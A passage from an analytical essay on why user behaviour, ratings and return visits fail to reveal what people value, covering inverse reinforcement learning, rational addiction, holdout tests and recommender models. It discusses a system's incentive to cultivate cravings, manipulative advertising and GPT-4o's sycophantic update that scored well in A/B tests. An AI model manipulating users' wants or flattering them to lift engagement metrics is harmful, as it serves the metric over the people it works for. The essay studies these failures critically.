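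The simplicity argument also depends on the language the programs are written in. A language could be designed to give the realistic pair the one-character description "0" and every other pair a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward, add at most a small number of bits. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. Measuring running time as well as program length doesn't single out the realistic pair, because versions of the absurd pairs also run quickly.

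They conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex than absurd ones. Their arguments for this are qualitative. One is that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple recipe for deriving values from behaviour. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might not favour the absurd pairs, but it still wouldn't rule them out. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture.

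The result also covers only behaviour, and evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help identify their motive. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular tens. She stays in. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably lacks the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Someone who could see her reasoning could tell them apart, provided they interpreted its parts correctly. The experiments that separated wanting from liking also used evidence beyond choices, from facial expressions and dopamine.

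### Ambiguities that more data can cure

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish three reasons why behaviour can leave a reward ambiguous. The most harmless is rescaling, such as adding 5 to the value of every option or doubling every value. No data can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't need to be removed, because the person's order of preference stays the same.

A second source of ambiguity is having seen the person in too few environments. Suppose a user answers an evening message, which leads to a conversation, and she values a reward one step ahead at 90% of its full worth. In one explanation, answering is worth 0, having the conversation 10 and breaking it off 0. In another, answering is worth 9, having the conversation 0 and breaking it off −10. In both, answering and then talking is worth 9 in total, and answering and then breaking off is worth 0. She therefore behaves the same way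 whether she loves the conversations or likes answering and hates breaking off.

In general, an analyst can attach any number h(s) to each situation s and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

where β is the weight on the next step. What one step adds, the next step takes away, so every course of action from the same starting point gains or loses the same total. In the example, h is 10 during the conversation and 0 elsewhere. Recent work still starts from this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour identifies a reward only up to such a function h, even when the analyst knows β and how each action leads to the next situation.

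More behaviour can resolve this. If the chatbot is down for maintenance and the user knows that her answer will get no reply, she has no reason to answer for the sake of the conversation, but she would still answer if answering itself were worth 9. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a general theorem by Cao and colleagues that an analyst can identify the reward up to a constant by observing the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

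An analyst can also fix the value of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised-fiction readers that set the value of leaving to zero and could then infer the value of reading on. Setting it to zero is riskier for a companion app that makes leaving feel like a loss. If the fixed value is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

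These fixes assume that the analyst knows the planner. When he doesn't, the person's irrationality is a third source of ambiguity, and more behaviour may not remove it. Observing the user during maintenance shows whether she is drawn to the conversation, but not whether she is drawn by wanting or because she values it. A method that assumes she pursues what she values will count both wanting and valuing as reward.

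A perfect fit doesn't validate that assumption. In a trivial example from Rawat and Rust, the analyst sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If a user opens the app on 73% of evenings, opening gets a reward of −0.31 and staying away gets −1.31. In the standard model of noisy choice, these rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, and the same calculation works for any other user. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that a standard model can rationalise any policy that gives every action some chance. If people don't choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

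Successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. As with the video-game players, accurately predicting what people will use doesn't show whether they value it or only want it. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treated group would behave, and they note that some predictions are reliable even when the reward is only partly identified.

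### Small errors in the planner

In practice, researchers assume a planner that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the three most common assumptions: that people choose optimally, that they choose better options more often, and that they balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied. If the assumption is correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. The ambiguity may do harm in a new environment, such as the one an operator would create by stopping the evening messages.

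Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong assumption about how people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

How much a user discounts the future is also hard to learn from her choices. Suppose a late-night session gives her 5 units of benefit and leaves her tired the next day. The tiredness may do 4 units of harm, of which she counts 90% when she decides, or 6 units, of which she counts 60%. Either way, she counts 3.6 units of harm against the session, so she stays up equally often. If on reflection she would count the harm in full, the session is worth +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

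Economists who model sequences of choices often deal with this by assuming a discount factor. Rawat and Rust point to a proof by Abbring and Daljord that researchers can identify it from choices, but only if people's expectations are accurate and their rewards satisfy certain restrictions. This is better than assuming the number, but these conditions are also assumptions that need defending.

These models usually also assume exponential discounting, in which each period of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later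 benefit 30, and the person divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so he buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home.

Someone who saw only the unused membership might conclude that he didn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, observed behaviour is generally not enough to identify the best policy by their own reward. The ambiguity therefore matters even if the environment stays the same.

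### Rational addiction and the case of milk

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction avoids the problem by assuming that addicts plan ahead and choose what is best for them. On that assumption, heavy use is evidence of value even when it looks compulsive.

If people plan ahead, their present use should depend on the use they expect later. Smoking, for example, fell before the tax increases that Gruber and Köszegi studied. The standard test, which Becker and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, predicts use in each period from the price and from use in the periods just before and after. Economists count the result as support for the theory of rational addiction if future use helps to predict present use in the way the theory implies.

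Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard test to foods that nobody considers addictive. In aggregate consumption data, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. In simulated data, they found that such false results were likely whenever consumption was strongly correlated from one period to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices also made them likely.

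The correlation over time is the easiest of these to understand. A town that drinks a lot of milk this year will probably drink a lot next year, because roughly the same families live there. Next year's consumption therefore helps predict this year's, even though no one is planning their future milk consumption. Total chatbot use may be just as steady, so a similar test on monthly totals could wrongly indicate foresight.

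Dragone and Raggi argue that the standard equation is at fault, not the theory. Their replacement explains present use by past use and leaves out future use. With this equation, milk consumption looks habit-forming but shows no sign of forward planning, while cigarette consumption still fits rational addiction.

Even if economists can distinguish planning from mere persistence, evidence of planning would not show that users do what they value on reflection, because the present-biased smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's model also look ahead.

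### When the system changes the person

So far, the planner and the reward have been fixed facts about the person. But advertising software might show someone a manipulative advert, record that she buys the product and infer that she likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann model such cases by giving every situation two versions, one in which the person acts as she ordinarily would and one in which the system has changed her behaviour so that she pursues some new goal.

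They consider two planners, one that is rational whether or not the system intervenes and one that is rational only when the system leaves her alone. They also consider two rewards, her original one and one that switches to the new goal after the intervention. Of the four resulting explanations, her behaviour rules out only the one in which she is always rational and keeps her original reward, because it predicts that the intervention would change nothing. In the first of the remaining three, she has truly adopted the new goal. In the second, her values are the same and the system has overridden them. In the third, the system has taken over her behaviour and happens to have steered it towards values she now holds. For a chatbot, the first two correspond roughly to growing value and cultivated wanting.

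A system that is unsure which explanation is true may even have a reason to change people. Suppose leaving a user alone is worth 10 by her present values. Giving her an easily satisfied craving is worth 7 by those values, but 100 if satisfying the craving becomes what she values. If the system puts the chance of that change at 5%, the expected value of creating the craving is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 7 = 11.65. This is more than 10, so the system creates it. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann derive the incentive for the general case.

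They define overriding someone as putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, measured by her own reward. This matches the intuition about manipulative adverts, but an analyst can apply it only if he already knows her reward. They acknowledge that it also implies a system overrides a person whenever it fails to make her perfectly rational.

### Does psychology narrow the planners enough?

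Knowledge of human psychology rules out the absurd pairs of planner and values. We have good reason to think that people don't consistently pursue what they value least, and that their values affect what they do. Research on incentive salience further narrows the set of possible planners by showing what strengthens wanting.

A more realistic planner improves the inferences. Skalse and Abate describe experiments in which Chan and colleagues used models of choice from behavioural psychology. Using the wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. But Shah and colleagues met serious practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner from data. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

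But these restrictions rule out neither the value explanation nor the wanting explanation, because both describe ordinary human processes that a realistic planner has to allow for. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot may come to value the conversations as she gets better at them. She may also come to want them more because a cheerful message arrives every evening.

Psychologists also can't determine by measurement alone which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An experiment could show that a message doubles the number of sessions, but not whether the extra sessions are errors. Judging that requires a normative assumption,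 meaning one about which behaviour or judgement expresses a person's values.

Psychology could help more by measuring how much a service adds to wanting. In the evening-message example, value and wanting add up to +1 after four months. If good evidence showed that such messages add between 0 and 0.5 to wanting, and that users started with none, value would have to lie between 0.5 and 1, and the operator should keep the service open. If the messages could add as much as 2, value could be anywhere from −1 to +1, and the decision would remain unsettled. Experiments on drugs and food can't supply this number for a chatbot.

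## The comparisons missing from the log

To find out how much a chatbot has increased its users' wanting, an analyst has to answer two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the chatbot caused the change in its users or they would have changed anyway. The second is whether their wanting grew or they came to value the chatbot more. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

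| | Wanting grew | Valuing grew |
|---|---|---|
| The system caused it | A companion app ends every chat with a teaser. After three months a man opens it six times a night, enjoys it no more than he did at first and wishes he didn't. | A music service kept adding lute pieces to a woman's evening playlist. She now hears things in them that she used to miss, and on reflection she is glad of the taste. |
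| Something else caused it | A man gambled compulsively for years before he tried a chatbot. The football season has started, and he asks it for odds every hour. | A woman's son marries into a family in Porto. She decides to learn Portuguese and practises with a chatbot every morning. |

Only the man with the companion app shows cultivated wanting. Treating every change that a system causes as manipulation would mean objecting to the lute as well. The gambler's compulsion came before the chatbot, although the chatbot may be making it worse. Most real changes are mixtures. The woman with the playlist might owe half her taste to a friend who plays the lute, and might also feel a pull towards the app that has little to do with music.

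*Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses on the origin of preferences and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift them. It measures the shift as the gap between how someone's preferences develop under the system's policy and how they would develop under a baseline policy. Someone has to choose that baseline, and according to the paper, the right choice depends on culture and stage of life. The paper's main concern is shifts that leave people worse off, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether a shift does so, since the companion app and the music service could produce equally large gaps.

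### The counterfactuals

Consider a user who has received evening messages from a chatbot for four months and has a 73% chance of starting a session tonight. An analyst could compare her with the same woman under three other histories:

- Never exposed: she spent those months without the chatbot and gets access to it tonight. If her chance of a session would then be 27%, exposure added 46 percentage points.
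- Exposed to another system: she spent them with a chatbot that sends only one message a week. If her chance would be 45%, this design added 28 points compared with that one.
- Withdrawn: she used this chatbot until a month ago and then had no access to it until tonight. If her chance would be 60%, a month away takes off 13 points.

The 73% and 27% come from the earlier example, and the other two figures are also invented. Each comparison suits a different decision. A regulator considering a ban needs the comparison with people who never had the chatbot, though many of them would have used a competitor's. A designer needs the comparison with another design, and a user thinking of taking a break needs the comparison with withdrawal.

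Withdrawal is the easiest of these comparisons to arrange, but it is a poor substitute for never having been exposed. Here it would put the effect of exposure at 13 points instead of the true 46, because most of the effect outlasts a month away. In practice, too, the political effects of turning on X's algorithmic feed persisted after users went back to a chronological one, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

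### Why logs lack these comparisons

No user can be observed both with and without the messages over the same period, so the comparison has to come from other people or other times. An ordinary log offers few good comparisons. If every user receives the messages, there is no unexposed group. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes this as the usual position of observational studies, which assume one recommendation principle for the whole population and struggle to establish causes. A user's first week can serve as a baseline, but four months later her choices may have changed because winter ended, she lost her job or the operator installed a better model.

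When exposure does vary between users, it usually follows their past behaviour. For example, a chatbot might have 500 night owls, of whom 60% return on any given night, and 500 early sleepers, of whom 20% return. A teaser has no effect on anyone, but the system has learned to send it to people who tend to come back, so it goes to 400 of the night owls and 100 of the early sleepers. Of the 500 people who get the teaser, 260 (52%) return, compared with 140 (28%) of the 500 who don't, so the teaser appears to raise the return rate by 24 percentage points.

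An analyst who knows who the night owls are can compare those who received the teaser with those who didn't, and will find no effect. This is possible only because some night owls went without the teaser and some early sleepers received it. Statisticians call this condition overlap, which means that each action must have some chance of occurring whatever the user's relevant background. If the system had sent the teaser to every night owl and to nobody else, no comparison in the log could separate the effect of the teaser from the effect of being a night owl.

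Overlap often fails on digital platforms, as Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, point out. A platform's actions may follow from past consumption without any randomness, and the longer the history that an analyst must hold constant, the harder it is to find two users who match. Their way round the problem is to treat the user and the platform as parts of one system that evolves over time:

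consumption this week = f(consumption last week) + g(recommendations last week) + shock

recommendations this week = h(consumption this week) + r(recommendations last week)

The analyst wants to know g, the effect of recommendations on consumption. A shock is a change in consumption with an outside cause, as when a jump in the price of Bitcoin sends people to cryptocurrency videos. The platform responds by recommending more such videos, and because r carries recommendations forward, it keeps doing so for a while. Two users who watched the same things last week may have received different recommendations because one of them watched cryptocurrency videos the week before. The analyst can then identify g by comparing what they watch this week. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks at two time steps are sufficient to identify g if the platform is responsive enough to pass them on, while a single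 shock generally isn't.

This assumes that only last week's consumption and recommendations affect this week's consumption. If the Bitcoin enthusiast has kept an interest that didn't show in last week's viewing, the analyst will wrongly attribute it to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in the description of each week, which works to the extent that someone has measured them.

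Users' logged choices can change even when their tastes don't. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Users chose items based partly on what they knew of their own tastes and partly on the items' positions in a ranked list. When the recommendation algorithms retrained repeatedly on behaviour they had already influenced, users' choices became more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, without a corresponding gain in utility. Someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that tastes were converging. A simulation can't show how large this effect is on a real platform, but it supports Chaney and colleagues' advice that operators record what the recommendation system was doing alongside what users did.

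An operator has an advantage over an outsider here because it can know everything that went into its recommendations and adjust for all of it. In practice, operators often give up this advantage. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo, describes a team that lets an extra user feature influence its recommendations for a day. The team then drops the feature to save engineering effort and trains a simpler model on that day's log. If the feature is whether a user is a night owl, the simpler model makes the same mistake about the teaser described above. In the paper's simulation, the click rate dropped for a day and recovered once the team trained on logs that the feature hadn't influenced.

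The same mistake can last much longer in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system. Suppose version B uses the feature, version A ignores it, and both learn from a pooled log. Version A then performs worse than it should for as long as the test runs, which makes B look better than it is. Merkov and colleagues find that giving each version its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

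Finally, dissatisfied users leave. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 new users give a chatbot four stars and 400 give it two, for an average of 3.2. If 300 of the dissatisfied users quit, the average among the rest is 3.7, although nobody has changed their rating. An analyst can avoid this error by following only the people who stayed throughout, but the results then apply only to people who were willing to stay through four months of evening messages.

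### Past use or a lasting difference

It is hard to explain why chatbot users repeat their choices, too. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses the term true state dependence when past choices influence present ones, and spurious state dependence when past choices predict present ones only because they reveal unmeasured differences between people.

He explains the difference with urns. Each user has an urn of red and black balls. Every evening she draws a ball, has a session if it is red, and puts it back. If all the urns have the same contents and never change, her past sessions don't help predict whether she will have one tonight.

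Now suppose half the users have urns with 80% red balls and the other half have urns with 20%. The contents still never change. Across all users, the chance of a session is 68% on the evening after a session and 32% on the evening after none. Yesterday's session seems to double the chance of one today, even though it had no effect on any user.

In another version, everyone starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn. After the first evening, the chance of a session is 67% for those who had one and 33% for those who didn't. These figures are almost the same as before, but this time the first session changed the chance of another. Heckman adds a case in which the contents of the urns change at random, regardless of what anyone draws. Past sessions then predict the near future well and the distant future badly, again without causing anything.

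To distinguish these cases, an analyst has to follow the same people over time and allow each of them a personal starting point:

session today = personal intercept + δ × (number of past sessions) + noise

If δ is above zero, past sessions raise the chance of another. An analyst who gives everyone the same intercept will overestimate δ, because frequent users have both more past sessions and a higher chance of a session today. Heckman found this bias in data on married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before did make present work more likely, but methods that handled differences between women poorly greatly overstated the effect. The unmeasured differences also faded over time, so even a fixed intercept for each woman would not have captured them properly.

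Following individual users is sometimes not enough to tell whether their past sessions changed them. In the version where each draw adds a ball of the same colour, every possible sequence of sessions is exactly as probable as it would be if nobody ever changed and users' fixed chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. No number of such sequences could show which explanation is true, but an interruption from outside could. If a server failure prevents some randomly chosen users from having a session on Monday, and they are still using the chatbot less than other users on Thursday, their past sessions must have affected their later use.

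Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) rely on outside variation of this sort in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, where most of them worked. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million US users. In their model, the appeal of a title depends on how well it fits the viewer's current tastes, and increases if Netflix recommends it. The model calculates current tastes from the sequence of titles the viewer has already watched.

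Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so the bonus is hard to separate from taste. But its system also shows some titles partly at random to learn from the response. Among viewers the system can't tell apart, some see a title and others don't, and the difference in what they watch gives the bonus. These recommendations also lead some people to watch things by chance, which helps show how one title affects later choices. The endings of films and series help too, because viewers then have to look for something new.

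To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed particular categories of title more or less often. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what they did. The researchers then compared a viewer who receives a recommendation for a title with an average viewer who doesn't, and who is less likely to watch it. They attributed 51% of the gap to the first viewer's greater inclination to watch the title anyway, 42% to her stronger response to being shown it, and only 7% to the effect a recommendation has on the average viewer, whereas a naive comparison would have attributed the whole gap to the recommendation.

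This is good evidence about the effect of today's recommendations but weaker evidence about where tastes come from. Zielnicki and colleagues cite Heckman's problem, but say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating its two sources. If a viewer has watched three baking shows, the model raises its estimate of her taste for baking, whether the shows gave her the taste or she always had it. Netflix may have recommended all three, so what the model treats as her own inclination can include the effects of earlier recommendations. The researchers also decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare.

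### When the user lacks the comparison too

A system can also change people's choices by giving them information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, which found that recommendations changed what people believed about films and led them to find out more. People were more likely to watch a film when they expected it to be good and were less uncertain about it. A system that changes choices in this way may be helping people find what they were looking for.

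Exposure can also prevent people from learning what they like. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns her own tastes from experience. Each experience may combine several goods, and she feels only its total utility, plus some noise. She estimates what each good is worth to her by fitting a regression to everything she has tried.

Suppose a chatbot always mixes advice with flattery. The advice is worth 2 to a user and the flattery −1, but she believes they are worth 1 and 0. She expects a conversation to be worth 1 and, on average, it is, so she has no reason to revise either belief, however many conversations she has. A conversation with advice but no flattery would be worth 2 when she expected 1, and she would begin to correct her beliefs.

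Della Lena and colleagues prove that a person will eventually learn all her tastes if and only if her experiences keep adding information about each good separately as well as about the mixtures she usually gets. If the provider stops offering something, she stops learning what it is worth to her. She learns fastest overall when she tries each good on its own and equally often. A provider who doesn't know her tastes can slow her learning most by repeating the combinations she already gets most often, and can speed it up by breaking them apart. A recommender that favours popular items tends to repeat those combinations, whether or not anyone intended it.

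The model assumes an idealised consumer who remembers everything and whose tastes never change, so it cannot represent cultivated wanting. But it does show a difficulty with asking users in order to tell cultivated wanting from genuine valuing. On the working definition, valuing depends on what a person would stand by on informed reflection. Someone who has only ever had advice and flattery together is poorly informed about each, so if she were asked in a survey whether she would miss the flattery, she would be guessing.

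### What a holdout measured by returns can identify

The standard remedy for missing counterfactuals is a holdout, a group of users chosen at random not to receive the system or feature. A perfect holdout for the evening messages would use a lottery to decide who receives them, train each group's chatbot only on that group's log, and count anyone who quits as having no sessions from then on. Suppose that after four months, 73% of the users who receive messages have a session on a given evening, compared with 27% of the holdout. The lottery made the groups alike on average in every other respect, so the messages caused the difference.

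As before, v is the value of a session, w is wanting and m is rating distortion. Write h₁ for the exposure history of users who received the messages and h₀ for that of the holdout. If users within each group are alike and F is the logistic function, a 73% chance of a session means that v + w is +1, and a 27% chance means that it is −1. The experiment therefore identifies

Δ(v + w) = [v(h₁) + w(h₁)] − [v(h₀) + w(h₀)] = 2

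where Δ stands for the change that the messages caused. (If users differ, the experiment still identifies the change in the average chance of a session, but converting it into units of v + w takes further assumptions.)

The experiment shows only that the change in value and the change in wanting add up to 2. Either could account for the whole increase. The messages may even have reduced the value of a session by 1, perhaps by interrupting dinner, while increasing wanting by 3. A larger experiment would not help, because the earlier argument for moving any amount from v to w applies at every exposure history, and therefore to both groups.

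Ratings don't settle the matter either. If users who receive messages give four stars on average and users in the holdout give two, then Δ(v + m) is also 2. Subtracting one result from the other shows that wanting and rating distortion changed by the same amount, but that amount could be 0, 2 or 3.

*Constructive Alignment* has the same limit if an analyst describes preferences as probabilities of actions, one of the options it mentions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then 0.16 bits for the two groups, whether the messages increased value or wanting.

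Something close to this happened when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that A/B tests before the launch seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. If flattery makes people rate a chatbot more highly or return to it more often, without making it more useful to them, a randomised test scored on ratings or return visits will correctly show that the new version does better on those measures.

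A holdout still answers the question of origin for this feature, in this population and over this period. It rules out that the messages only reached people who were already keen, or that everyone's use rose with the football season. It also shows how many extra sessions the messages caused, which an operator would multiply by the value of a session if it knew that value. But it doesn't detect compulsions that users already had. Random assignment puts about the same share of compulsive gamblers in both groups, so their compulsion cancels out of the comparison unless the messages make it worse.

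If the operator has independent evidence that the messages don't reduce wanting, then Δw is at least zero, and the result also sets an upper limit of 2 units on the value the messages added to a session. Under the same assumption, a test that found no effect on use would mean that the messages added no value. Without that assumption, finding no effect would show very little, because a fall in value and an equal rise in wanting would also leave use unchanged.

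## Assumptions that read value from sessions, returns and ratings

A holdout can show that evening messages caused extra sessions, but dividing that effect between value and wanting requires an assumption about how people behave. Researchers have built models on such assumptions, inferring value from how long people stay, when they come back, or how they rate their experience. Each model works if its assumption is true, so we need to ask whether the assumption would still hold for users whose wanting a system had cultivated.

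Behaviour alone is a doubtful guide to what users value, even before the system changes them. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning desires about which desires to act on. It cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. The experimenters concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

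### Session length

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether she would like a refill or would rather he put the bowl out of reach. Their model applies the same idea to someone going through a feed of posts or videos. It divides her into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as hers. Four numbers describe a session:

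- v̄ is the average value of an item while she is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her interest continues. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.

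She watches for as long as she is interested, and then for as long as each item happens to hook her. If she visits at all, this gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The net value corresponds to v(h) in the earlier model, which is the value of a session compared with the user's next-best use of her time. Suppose two users both have v̄ = 5 and W = 1, but one has lasting interests and is hard to hook, while the other loses interest quickly and is easy to hook.

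| | p = 0.2, q = 0.8 | p = 0.8, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items watched while interested | 5 | 1.25 |
| Items watched after interest ends | 0.25 | 4 |
| Average session length | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Average net value of a session | 19.75 | 1.0 |

The sessions are equally long on average, but one user gets almost twenty times as much out of them.

A more detailed record of session lengths would not help tell the two users apart. The number of items until her interest ends follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses up to the first head. So does the number of items from that point to the end of the session, if we count the last interesting item again. The session length is the sum of these two counts minus one, as Kleinberg and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Swapping p and q swaps the distributions of the two counts, so their sum has the same distribution as before.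 For both users, 16% of sessions last one item, 16% last two and 13% last three. The average value v̄ does not affect session length either.

Session length is sometimes a good guide to value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing content for the longest sessions is nearly optimal for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, average values all lie within 0.1 of 5, and the best content for the user produces sessions of five items. By their formula, maximising session length then loses the user at most 1.3 units of value from a session worth about 20.

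Cultivated wanting violates the condition on moreishness, because a system that strengthens wanting during sessions raises moreishness (p). Kleinberg and colleagues hold each user's responses fixed in their model and leave habit formation to future work.

The condition on equal value can fail without any wanting. Someone who needs to fix a tap might watch one clear video worth 5, for a net value of 4 after subtracting 1 per video watched. If she needs five videos worth 1.5 each, the net value is 2.5. A system that maximises session length would choose the five videos, even though she watches them only to fix the tap.

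### The decision to visit

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly anticipates what will happen if she does. A visit therefore shows that she expects a net value of at least zero. Both users in the table meet this condition, so their visits on an ordinary evening do not distinguish 19.75 from 1.0.

Their visits do differ when something better comes up. Suppose friends are in town and W rises from 1 to 1.5. A session is now worth about 17.1 to the first user, who still comes, and about −1.6 to the second, who stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If a change lengthens sessions but causes some users to stop visiting, it has probably made the content more moreish.

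The same reasoning explains why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. If q stays at 0.2 and an operator gradually raises p from zero, the average session grows from 1.25 items to 6.25 while its net value falls from 5 to zero. The record would look like steady improvement until the next small increase in p, when the user deletes the app.

These inferences depend on users visiting deliberately. In the notation used earlier, the model sets w to zero when the user decides whether to open the app, though impulse can govern her afterwards. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) likewise has a fully rational self decide whether to engage and an impulsive self determine for how long.

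Cultivated wanting can directly affect the decision to visit. If v̄ for the second user is lowered to 3, a session is worth −1.5 to her, and a deliberate user would stay away. But an evening message could bring her back before she has thought about it, and her sessions would have the same lengths as before. She would also visit if she did deliberate but wrongly expected to stop when she lost interest, because a session without the extra items would be worth 2.5. In both cases, it would be wrong to infer from her visits that she was getting at least some value from them.

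Kleinberg and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. When friends share a video in another app, the user may start watching without having decided to visit the platform. The researchers suggest that a platform that gets much of its traffic for some type of content this way might conclude that the content is moreish. A notification can also lead a user to start watching without that decision, although this comparison is ours.

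### Adding surveys and breaks

One way to separate the two users in the table is to ask people how worthwhile a session was and compare their answers with its length. Kleinberg and colleagues work out the expected relationship. A one-item session is worth 4 to either user, because both were interested in the item. A ten-item session is worth about 38 to the first user, who was probably interested nearly all the way through, but about −3 to the second, who probably lost interest after the first item or two. Satisfaction that rises with session length therefore suggests lasting interest, but if it eventually falls, moreishness is more likely.

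This comparison needs far fewer survey answers than scoring every item would, which is useful because platforms have much less survey data than behavioural data. It is also unaffected by some rating distortions. If everyone adds one star out of politeness, ratings for long and short sessions rise equally and the slope doesn't change. But if a long evening with an AI companion makes someone more reluctant to criticise it, the distortion grows with session length, and satisfaction could appear to rise when value was falling.

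An operator could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch. On average, the first user would say 5 items and the second 1.25, while each watched 5.25. The difference measures unwanted use. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising it, since someone who never visits has no unwanted use but may be missing something she would value.

Users' responses to a suggested break can help distinguish the two cases. About 5% of the items that the first user watches come after she has lost interest, compared with 76% for the second. A break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should rarely cut short the first user's sessions and often cut short the second's. Autoplay, which starts the next item automatically, has the opposite effect. If introducing it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

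Even this evidence depends on the assumption that adding a break restores deliberation without reducing the value of what follows. That might be false for a film or a conversation about a bereavement, where an interruption could spoil something the user cared about. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions rest on the designer's understanding of the change and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

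### When people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find it unsatisfactory that users in the previous model either always visit or never do. They let the rate of visits rise and fall with experience, and try to infer value from the timing of visits. They assume that a worthwhile session raises the chance of returning for a long time, while a merely gripping one has a strong effect that soon wears off.

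They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here the events are a user's sessions:

rate at time t = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over her past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The baseline μ covers visits that no earlier session prompted. On average, a past session directly prompts α₁ further sessions through impulse and α₂ through utility, which we call value. Both numbers depend on what the session contained and on two sets of tastes, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and an effect with decay rate β has a half-life of about 0.69/β.

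Agarwal and colleagues prove that all the parameters are identifiable, so unlimited data on visits would determine both sets of tastes. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The two decay rates are positive and different from each other.
- The analyst already knows the relevant features of every item, and how those features combine with tastes to give α₁ and α₂.
- What a user sees in a session does not depend on when she visited before.
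- The sessions are varied enough to reveal her taste for every feature, and there is some interval during which the content on offer stays fixed.

Agarwal and colleagues call the condition about earlier visits crucial. That condition is hard to reconcile with the loop described above, in which past visits affect future content because a chatbot shifts towards teasers when users return after them.

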